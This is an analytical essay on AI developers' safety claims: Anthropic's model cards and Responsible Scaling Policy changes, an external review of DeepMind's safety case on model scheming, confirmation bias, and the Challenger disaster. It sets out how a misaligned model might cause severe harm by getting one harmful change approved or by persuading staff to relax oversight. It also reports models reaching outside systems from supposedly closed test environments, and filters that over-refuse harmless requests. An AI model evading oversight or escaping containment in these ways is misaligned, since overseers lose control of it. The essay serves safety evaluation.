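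Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its own security standard, it changed the standard to exclude insiders with access to the systems that handle the model weights. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic couldn't meet the old version. The timing is consistent with Anthropic changing the standard to suit itself, but also with it finding the old wording unworkable when it tried to apply it. The exclusion matters either way, because an outside attacker can often start by hacking an insider.

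He was more worried about what would come later. He thought it was much easier to block misuse and keep model weights from criminals than to keep weights from governments or control a model that pursues its own aims. If a company can't show that it has solved the easier problems, outsiders have little reason to trust it with the harder ones.

### What Anthropic repaired in 2026

Anthropic's card for Opus 5 addresses several of these criticisms. For each biological test, it gives a threshold above which the company considers a score notable. On a virology test that includes images, the threshold was the experts' average of 0.221, and Opus 5 scored 0.59. On two long virology tasks, the threshold was 0.80, and the model scored 0.802 and 0.872.

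Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say "with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, the level for known weapons. It therefore chose the less favorable conclusion, treating Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 and applying the matching safeguards. It called the remaining catastrophic risk low "but still not negligible".

The reasoning is weaker for CB-2, the level for new weapons. On a test of analysing and designing RNA sequences, the model's average result beat the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants. The model also passed the benchmark on a test of predicting how virus shells assemble. Anthropic describes success on both tests as "necessary but insufficient" for the abilities that concern it. This explains why passing them doesn't put a model over the threshold, but it also means that no score on them could.

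Anthropic relied instead on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5. The automated tests were inconclusive because Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 and sometimes better, so the company pointed to how the models behaved on longer work. In one small experiment, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

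Three runs are weak evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't carried out such experiments at scale. It had judged that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, so it also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, the studies most likely to reveal a mistake in that judgement.

The comparison is still a better argument than the one for Sonnet 4. If Mythos 5 is below CB-2 and Opus 5 is weaker, then Opus 5 is also below CB-2. Anthropic reasoned similarly in its cards for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and Claude Sonnet 5 in June, saying that neither model advanced its capability frontier. As with Opus 5.5, each conclusion is no more reliable than the judgement about the stronger model.

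A developer can't defend the safety of its strongest model by comparing it with a stronger one. According to *Section 2* of hugobowne's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic now relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on overall judgement, and the model was too capable for many of the tests. In February, Mowshowitz had already written in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release that model but that its process "is breaking down". Yet in his review of the August risk report, he praised the company for disclosing alarming information it could have kept private. Readers now see more of the evidence, but the rules for using it to reach a decision are less definite.

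Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more definite. The company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and whether the model could come close to replacing its researchers. Outsiders can at least hold Anthropic to the first standard, though they depend on the company to measure the pace.

### Google DeepMind's argument about scheming

Gaps in reasoning are easier to find when a developer writes out the whole argument. In 2025, Google DeepMind published such an argument, called a safety case, about the risk of scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote out its argument about the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it called "very low but not negligible", and METR reviewed the argument.

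Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
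3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The argument is that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, so severe harm cannot happen. The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the premises.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that breaks a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a claim. The case succeeds only if no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion.

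The reviewers mainly criticized the premise about stealth. Google DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal analysis to support this reasoning and called it an intuitive analogy.

They also offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, one bad change passed through ordinary controls into a powerful system without any need for stealth.

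CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, though the reviewers had to choose that definition themselves. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone who meant harm would have escaped notice. But a misaligned model might need to get only one such change approved, and that takes much less than exceptional stealth.

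The reviewers also objected to the "or" in the second step. A stealthy model without situational awareness might find what it needs in its instructions, and a model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. They recommended that Google DeepMind argue that the model lacks both abilities, so that the case would still hold if one of those claims proved false.

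Google DeepMind did not precisely define several important terms, including "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness". It also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. In the abstract, Google DeepMind called the model "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, but in the diagram of its argument it made the stronger claim that the model "could not" cause it.

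The reviewers considered the test results moderate evidence that the model performed poorly on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, while a working system may also have memory, tools and access to company software. Google DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself, including that it had few human results for comparison and that a model can act faster than people can supervise it.

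The reviewers praised the work's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and Google DeepMind's decision to release the tests publicly. They said the company was more open about possible flaws than most developers. By arguing that the model was unable to scheme, the company had also avoided the harder task of proving that it wouldn't scheme if it could.

Their review had limits. Google DeepMind explained the intent behind its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with the reviewers. They therefore couldn't always tell whether an analysis was missing or merely unpublished, and they couldn't establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which is harsh if it was only research. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance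 2.0, and some of the complaints concern departures from that approach's conventions. The objections to the stealth premise don't depend on either point.

### Why authors find the evidence they want

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised safety cases long before AI developers began writing them. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she limited the term to an argument for why a system is safe. Anyone writing such an argument already knows what it should conclude. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among her objections. People writing a safety case look for evidence that supports each claim, and the task doesn't force them to look as hard for evidence against it.

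The standard example is RAF Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He explained in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety* (2013) that an exposed hot pipe had ignited leaking fuel.

The Ministry of Defence had outsourced a safety case for the aircraft in 2004 and 2005. In another speech, Haddon-Cave said the work produced a large amount of paper meant to show the aircraft was safe, but missed obvious risks. In the Review's executive summary, he blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The people responsible treated the safety case as paperwork and so lost the best chance to prevent the accident.

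Thirty years without this kind of disaster was evidence of safety, and it probably made searching for hazards seem pointless. AI developers have much shorter records, and their models change every few months. The parallel isn't exact, because Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and cynicism, but a sincere, hard-working author can still fall into confirmation bias.

Barrett and colleagues applied a remedy that Leveson had proposed by first trying to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not safe to deploy. They wrote three "counter-cases", which challenged Google DeepMind's reliance on its tests, on human oversight, and on evidence about the model without evidence about the company's processes. A developer could have its own staff do this, provided it did not penalize them for showing that a model was unsafe.

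Leveson also favoured prescribing the process companies must follow. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), she argued that a company following such a process doesn't get to choose which evidence a regulator sees. Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, replied by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a big problem, the engineers who assess civil aircraft don't suffer badly from it. His question suggests that professional norms and outside checks may matter more than the format of the argument.

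Researchers who work on safety cases disagree about how serious a problem confirmation bias is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) wrote that some objections to safety cases rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write them only at the end of development, but accepted that the risk of confirmation bias was credible. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reports research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of the bias. A prescribed process has a further weakness for AI, because people have not yet agreed on the right process.

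### When a developer "cannot rule out" danger

A developer that "cannot rule out" that its model has reached a threshold has proved neither danger nor safety. Whether it then needs stronger safeguards depends on who bears the burden of proof. It needs them if it has to prove that the model is safe, but it can carry on as before if someone has to prove that the model is dangerous.

One reason to put the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds most of the evidence. Another is that wrongly judging a model safe can do far more harm than adding unnecessary safeguards. Suppose stronger safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p. They are worth adding when p is greater than C/L. If L is 1,000 times C, they are worth adding when p is above 0.1%, so a developer shouldn't wait until the loss is more likely than not.

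Safeguards do have drawbacks, including for harmless users. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's August post described asking Claude Opus how a fictional galactic empire might control its frontier planets. The reply stopped mid-sentence, apparently because a filter had mistaken genetically engineered characters for a biological threat.

Anthropic accepted the burden of proof for Opus 5 at CB-1, where doubt was enough to bring in the safeguards. At CB-2 it concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, although its evidence was far from conclusive. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5 had shown a similar tension in November 2025. dave-engineer (2025), a blogger, quoted Anthropic's determination that the model crossed neither its threshold for automated AI research nor the one for the most serious weapons, but noted that Anthropic still could not rule something out. "Does not cross" was therefore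 a judgement about the balance of evidence, which is a lower standard than proof.

Whether a model is judged safe also depends on how high the threshold is set. The blogger pointed out that Anthropic had partly defined its next level of danger as raising a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. A model could give such a state a great deal of help without reaching that threshold.

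Companies can also admit doubt more easily at some thresholds than at others. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic explains that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it may discuss the question in less detail. A company in that position loses little by admitting doubt, but one that hasn't built the safeguards may have to delay a release if it does so.

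## Whether a safety mission makes an organisation trust itself too much

When tests don't settle how dangerous a model is, someone at the company has to decide how much doubt to accept. At a company founded to make AI safe, that person may well have taken the job out of concern about AI's dangers. Some critics suspect that people who see themselves as the careful ones check their own work less and excuse more, though one might expect their concern to make them stricter than their counterparts elsewhere.

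The claim is easiest to test by comparing two companies with the same evidence about a model and the same money at stake, where the staff of only one believe that their company is unusually careful. If the claim is true, that company will look less hard for flaws in its tests, accept weaker evidence for a reassuring conclusion, and more readily excuse its own rule-breaking. But people who worry about safety might also look harder for flaws than others do. Both effects could occur in the same company, so the claim is true only if the complacency outweighs the extra vigilance.

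Nobody can run an experiment on AI developers to test whether a safety mission makes them trust themselves too much. The available evidence comes from psychology, from accidents in other fields, and from what the companies have promised and what they then did.

### Evidence from psychology

Psychologists have good evidence for self-serving judgement, the tendency to see a question in the way that suits one's own side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of participants read the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, guessed what the judge had awarded, and tried to settle the case as plaintiff and defendant. The plaintiffs guessed much higher than the defendants, even though participants could earn money by guessing accurately. When the researchers assigned the roles only after people had read the file, the gap shrank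 and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%. Employees of an AI company are in a similar position to the participants who knew their roles from the start, because they already know which side they are on when they read test results.

People are also too optimistic about how well they will behave. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Epley and Dunning asked students whether they would buy a flower in a coming charity drive. 83% said they would, and they expected 56% of their fellow students to do so. Only 43% bought one, so the students' predictions about others were much more accurate than their predictions about themselves. They overrated both their own conduct and how it compared with their peers', a combination that Moore and Healy's account of ignorance does not readily explain. A company that promises to stop work if its models become too dangerous is making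 the same kind of prediction about itself, and outsiders may be able to predict its behaviour more accurately.

The evidence is weaker for moral licensing, the idea that a good deed, or a chance to show one's good character, makes people feel free to behave worse afterwards. Monin and Miller (2001) found that people who had a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to favour a man for a job. If the effect carries over to companies, publishing a long safety report might make staff feel entitled to a risky release.

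Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies of moral licensing and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, but published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones. Blanken and colleagues had earlier failed three times to repeat one well-known experiment. Urban, Bahník and Kohlová (2019) also failed three times to show that buying environmentally friendly products makes people cheat. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for missing unpublished results, the average effect became small or disappeared, depending on the method. These experiments measured behaviour minutes after a single good deed, whereas an employee may spend years thinking of the company as virtuous.

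Groupthink is a better-known idea with similarly mixed support. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to explain disasters such as the failed American invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He argued that close-knit groups under pressure come to value agreement over accuracy. One symptom he listed was an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, which is close to what critics say about safety-focused companies. But Janis chose his cases knowing how they had ended. When Tetlock and colleagues (1992) tested his model on accounts of government decisions, they found that groupthink was predicted by faults in how the group was organised and led, not by how close-knit it was.

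If Tetlock is right, a company's procedures matter more than its employees' shared beliefs. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal reviewers who did not write a risk report look for weaknesses in it, and staff can report violations anonymously. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate, and both also want the company to succeed.

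### Challenger and slowly changing standards

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had stiffened in the cold. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching at such a low temperature. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

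In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA managers had mostly followed safety rules. Like many people, she had first thought that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. When engineers first found damage to an O-ring in 1981, they studied it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and classified it as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, although the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan called this gradual change "normalisation of deviance".

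The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked people at NASA how often they expected to lose a shuttle. He reported their answers in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). Working engineers estimated around 1 flight in 100, while management's estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68 flights.

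The 24 successful flights before the accident could not have settled the disagreement. If the engineers were right that about 1 flight in 100 would end in a loss, NASA had a 79% chance of completing all 24 safely. If the managers were right that it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The record therefore only slightly favoured the managers' estimate, but every safe landing probably felt to them like confirmation.

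Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure and did not decide between them. The managers might have wanted to protect NASA's funding by assuring the government of the agency's success, or they might have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers.

Vaughan's study of the Challenger launch shows that conscientious experts can come to accept a danger through a series of reasonable decisions. It provides little evidence about the effect of a safety mission, because NASA did not see itself as the careful competitor in a reckless industry. The study also examines a case that ended in disaster, and many other organisations have presumably reclassified an odd result as acceptable and been right.

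AI developers often revise their standards, and some revisions are improvements. Loosening a standard is more suspicious when the company has just failed to meet it and has no new evidence that the risk is smaller. Anthropic's 2025 decision to exclude many insiders from the threats its security standard covers, shortly before it had to meet that standard, fits this description better than most of its other changes.

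### An early warning about self-trust

This worry is older than today's AI companies. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, explaining why he would not recommend donating to the institute, a small non-profit that wanted to make sure advanced AI would be safe. Some of his objections were technical, and others were about the people there. He thought they considered themselves exceptionally rational without the achievements to show for it, and that they did too little that could have proved them wrong.

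Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, accepted much of the criticism of its management and pointed to recent improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, disputed Karnofsky's suggestion that developers could avoid much of the danger by building AI as a tool that answers questions instead of an agent that acts. Better management addressed part of the complaint, but it could not show that the staff were right to trust their own judgement, because nobody had yet built the kind of AI they were reasoning about.

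Karnofsky later came to take the danger much more seriously. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety framework, so he now faces a criticism much like the one he once made. Some of it comes from Nate Soares, president of the institute Karnofsky had criticised, which is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

### The argument that careful developers should lead

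Anthropic's leaders say that the company can do more for safety by competing at the frontier than by staying out. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. Other companies will build very powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Companies at the frontier have the most influence over how safely the industry builds it.
3. Anthropic is more careful than the company that would otherwise take its place.
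4. Anthropic's participation does not speed up the race, or lower standards, enough to cancel the benefit.

Whether a careful company should compete depends heavily on how accurately it judges itself. Suppose, hypothetically, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads and 5% if the careful one does, and that competing gives the careful company a 50% chance of leading. The overall risk then falls from 10% to 7.5%, so competing is worthwhile unless the extra competition raises both companies' risks by more than a third. If the careful company has overrated itself and its true figure is 9%, the overall risk falls only to 9.5%, and faster competition would cancel the benefit by raising both risks by about a twentieth.

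Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the premise about influence in a reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top" and says he has repeatedly learned that it works far better when Anthropic is at the frontier. There is some evidence for this. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others followed. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks. But competitors may also copy Anthropic when it lowers its standards.

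Amodei supports the claim that Anthropic takes greater care by listing decisions that cost it money. Its filters for biological questions block so many harmless requests that competitors use this to win customers. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, and Amodei thinks it gave up much of a several-month lead. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly. They are good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about safety, but a sincere company can still be wrong about how safe its models are.

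The premise about speed is the hardest to check because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 after working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. If he is right, each company's presence makes the other move faster.

Several observations would count against the whole argument. A careful company might slow down and find that its competitors did the same. Its safeguards might be no better than theirs. It might gain a clear lead and not use the time for safety. Anyone defending the argument should say in advance which of these would change their mind, because each is easy to explain away: the competitors slowed down for other reasons, the safeguards will matter later, or the lead was too small.

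Without such limits, a company can use the argument to justify almost anything. Nearly every safety measure takes time or money, which reduces the careful company's lead. If losing the lead is dangerous, the company has a safety reason to skip the measure. Calvin's list of complaints included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that this and two other items could have been handled better. Competitors can use the argument too, but at most one company can be right that it is the most careful.

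None of this makes the argument false. If a firm is more careful than its rivals and the race will continue regardless, it should probably stay in. But people inside such a firm have strong motives to accept both premises, so the argument needs limits that the firm cannot easily reinterpret. Anthropic once had a limit of this kind in its safety framework.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

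Anthropic (2023) wrote in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind. It added in a footnote that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one. In the statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's interest in such policies, said it was adopting its own "unilaterally" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable part.

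The commitment had exceptions. Williams and Freund, AI governance researchers at GovAI, found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor on the verge of causing a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. On the opening page of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

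Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It divides the safeguards into those that Anthropic will maintain whatever others do and those that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Anthropic pauses training or delays release, with an exception for reckless competitors | Anthropic reports the risk and explains why it is going ahead, and promises delays only in limited cases |
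| Thieves backed by a state might steal the most capable models | Anthropic must have security that would stop them | Anthropic recommends such security to the industry |
| Models could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic must keep its existing level of protection | Anthropic keeps that protection |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost | No general commitment to match it | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it, but may not delay |

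Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The first case applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Anthropic itself judges whether a model is highly capable and whether the company is ahead.

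These do limit the argument for staying in the lead, since they specify when Anthropic should use its lead for safety. But they would not apply in the situation people fear most, when several companies are close together and at least one is careless. According to the changelog in version 3.4, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July.

### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main reason was that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to commit unilaterally "if competitors are blazing ahead". Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* reports that he denied this was a U-turn.

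Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three further reasons. Tests had left the company unsure whether its models had crossed some thresholds, which made it hard to persuade governments or competitors to act. American politicians had become less interested in regulating AI. And one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

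Less than a year earlier, in the 2025 policy, Anthropic had written that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". It had not yet defined the most demanding ones, so the statement was partly a guess. It looks overconfident, but at least one person closely involved in designing such policies had been less confident than the published text. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay published with the new policy, Karnofsky says that he had considered protection against states unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had supported the requirement anyway, hoping that the industry would "figure something out".

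Karnofsky's essay also gives unusually direct evidence about motivated reasoning. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have had to stop work if it decided that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to call the company's safeguards good enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions. He may be right, but his impression cannot establish this, because of the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described.

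His solution was to remove the penalty. If a high rating no longer forces the company to stop, its staff can report the risk more honestly. Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August is consistent with this, but the cybersecurity disclosures it cited could explain the change equally well. An honest rating also does less to protect people if it has no consequences.

The essay gives reason to doubt that good intentions are enough. Karnofsky believes the old policy made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak. The work required cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he thinks that without a public commitment, some would have given it attention and others would not. He also thinks the policy worked because this goal was difficult but achievable, and compares it to running faster when trying to beat a personal record instead of a world record. He argues for the new policy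 on the grounds that it sets more goals of this kind.

### What the critics answered

Many critics accept that competition is a problem but say that Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the commitment.

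Karnofsky replied that he had always expected the policy to change a great deal and had seen few specific examples of who had promised what. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The exceptions in the text support his view that the promise was never absolute, but they don't explain why employees would describe it as binding. If the commenter's account is right, those employees may have sincerely misjudged what their company would do under pressure, much as the students misjudged whether they would buy a flower.

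The commenter also made the more basic objection that a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it likes has not committed itself to anything. Karnofsky answers that rigid promises can force a company to do things that no longer help, especially when the technology changes this quickly. Both points seem right. A company can solve part of the problem by requiring someone else's consent to a change, but no outsider can veto changes to Anthropic's policy. The company's board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body within its governance.

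METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which helped to popularise such policies, warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, it also said that a company continuing because of reckless competitors should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps some of this by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks even when competitors add more, and by requiring the board and the Trust to approve the report if a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision. Karnofsky now thinks METR's language was too dramatic, because a company may spend years unable to prove either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous.

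The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the result as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, in an interview republished by the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show it was open for business. This suspicion was understandable, because on the day of the announcement the US defence secretary gave Amodei an ultimatum to loosen restrictions on military use of Claude. But Karnofsky says he had pushed for the change for about a year, which makes it less likely that Anthropic suddenly gave in to the Pentagon.

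Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to favour it on balance. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. If Anthropic had kept the old promise and relied on the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. But they thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. They also worried that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause much less alarm than a pause.

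### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject what it calls the company's reckless attempt to gain power in the name of the greater good. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, came close to this section's hypothesis when he described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", according to Constantin (2026), in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

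The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and AI safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving and Stephen Casper. They also include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Holly Elmore, who leads a campaign to pause it.

The center said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. It also accused the company of weakening its safety policy in February and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* identifies these as bills in California and New York.

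The charge about the policy is accurate in substance. The statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", but the company published the new text in February with a long explanation. The charge about investors describes a real tension, but both descriptions may be sincere, as with Mythos 5.2's cybersecurity skills. The lobbying charge is the most disputed. Amodei had already told Calvin that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

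A separate dispute concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic gave to congressional offices and that would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the main problem, which this response missed, was that the federal standard offered in exchange was too weak.

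Mint's report includes no reply from Anthropic to the statement, but Amodei's earlier answer to Calvin addresses many of the same points. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility, conceded some mistakes, and said he was proud of the company's overall record.

The number and variety of the signatories show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread. They are weaker evidence that any particular charge is true, because people who want AI development to speed up and people who want it to stop probably signed for different reasons. Some signatories also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Hendrycks has advised xAI.

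### Comparing Anthropic with its competitors

Four months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had ranked Anthropic first of nine companies in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic received a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mainly using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed.

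The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, and described this as "moving the goalposts". Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, listed putting development or deployment on hold as one response if safeguards were not ready. In its February 2025 revision, the company said its decision to adopt the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

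OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from further developing a model that remained at the Critical level after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

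Anthropic had broadened its own exception before either of these revisions. The other two companies may have followed its example, or all three may have felt the same pressure. In September 2025, however, Google DeepMind tightened its rules by extending its safety reviews to some large-scale uses of its models inside the company.

These changes are a rough test of whether a safety mission makes a company more likely to excuse itself. Meta has never presented itself primarily as a safety company, yet the reviewers said that it retreated from its commitments too. Competition seems enough to explain why companies weakened their commitments to pause. Anthropic's mission may still have affected how it explained the change. It presented a weaker promise as better for safety, while a company without such a mission could have just cited competition.

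The index is better evidence about rank. Its reviewers broadly agree that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, so that belief, if Anthropic's staff hold it, is not clearly overplacement. But Anthropic's margin over OpenAI and Google DeepMind is small, and grades based largely on public documents favour a company that publishes a lot. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for others to inspect and adapt.

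Most of the reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI, which could lower all the grades without changing the order. One reviewer, David Krueger, later signed the MisAnthropic Statement, as did Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. Signing it doesn't contradict the ranking, because a company can be the safest of nine and still be unsafe.

A good rank can lead a company to overestimate itself if its staff take leading the industry as a sign that their safeguards work. The same reviewers rated existential safety, which covers preparations against losing control of AI, as the industry's weakest category. To find out whether safety-focused companies overestimate themselves more than others do, researchers would need to record what each company predicts about its models and safeguards, how confident it is, and how often it is wrong.

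## How developers' claims compare with independent measurements and later events

Finding out whether a developer is overconfident requires comparing its claims with what turned out to be true. Outsiders have repeated some of the tests developers report. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models had reached the internet, and then other organisations' computers, from test environments the company had believed were closed.

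### Scoring a rating of "low"

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as she predicts. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains about one time in ten. If it rains three times in ten, she was too confident that it would stay dry.

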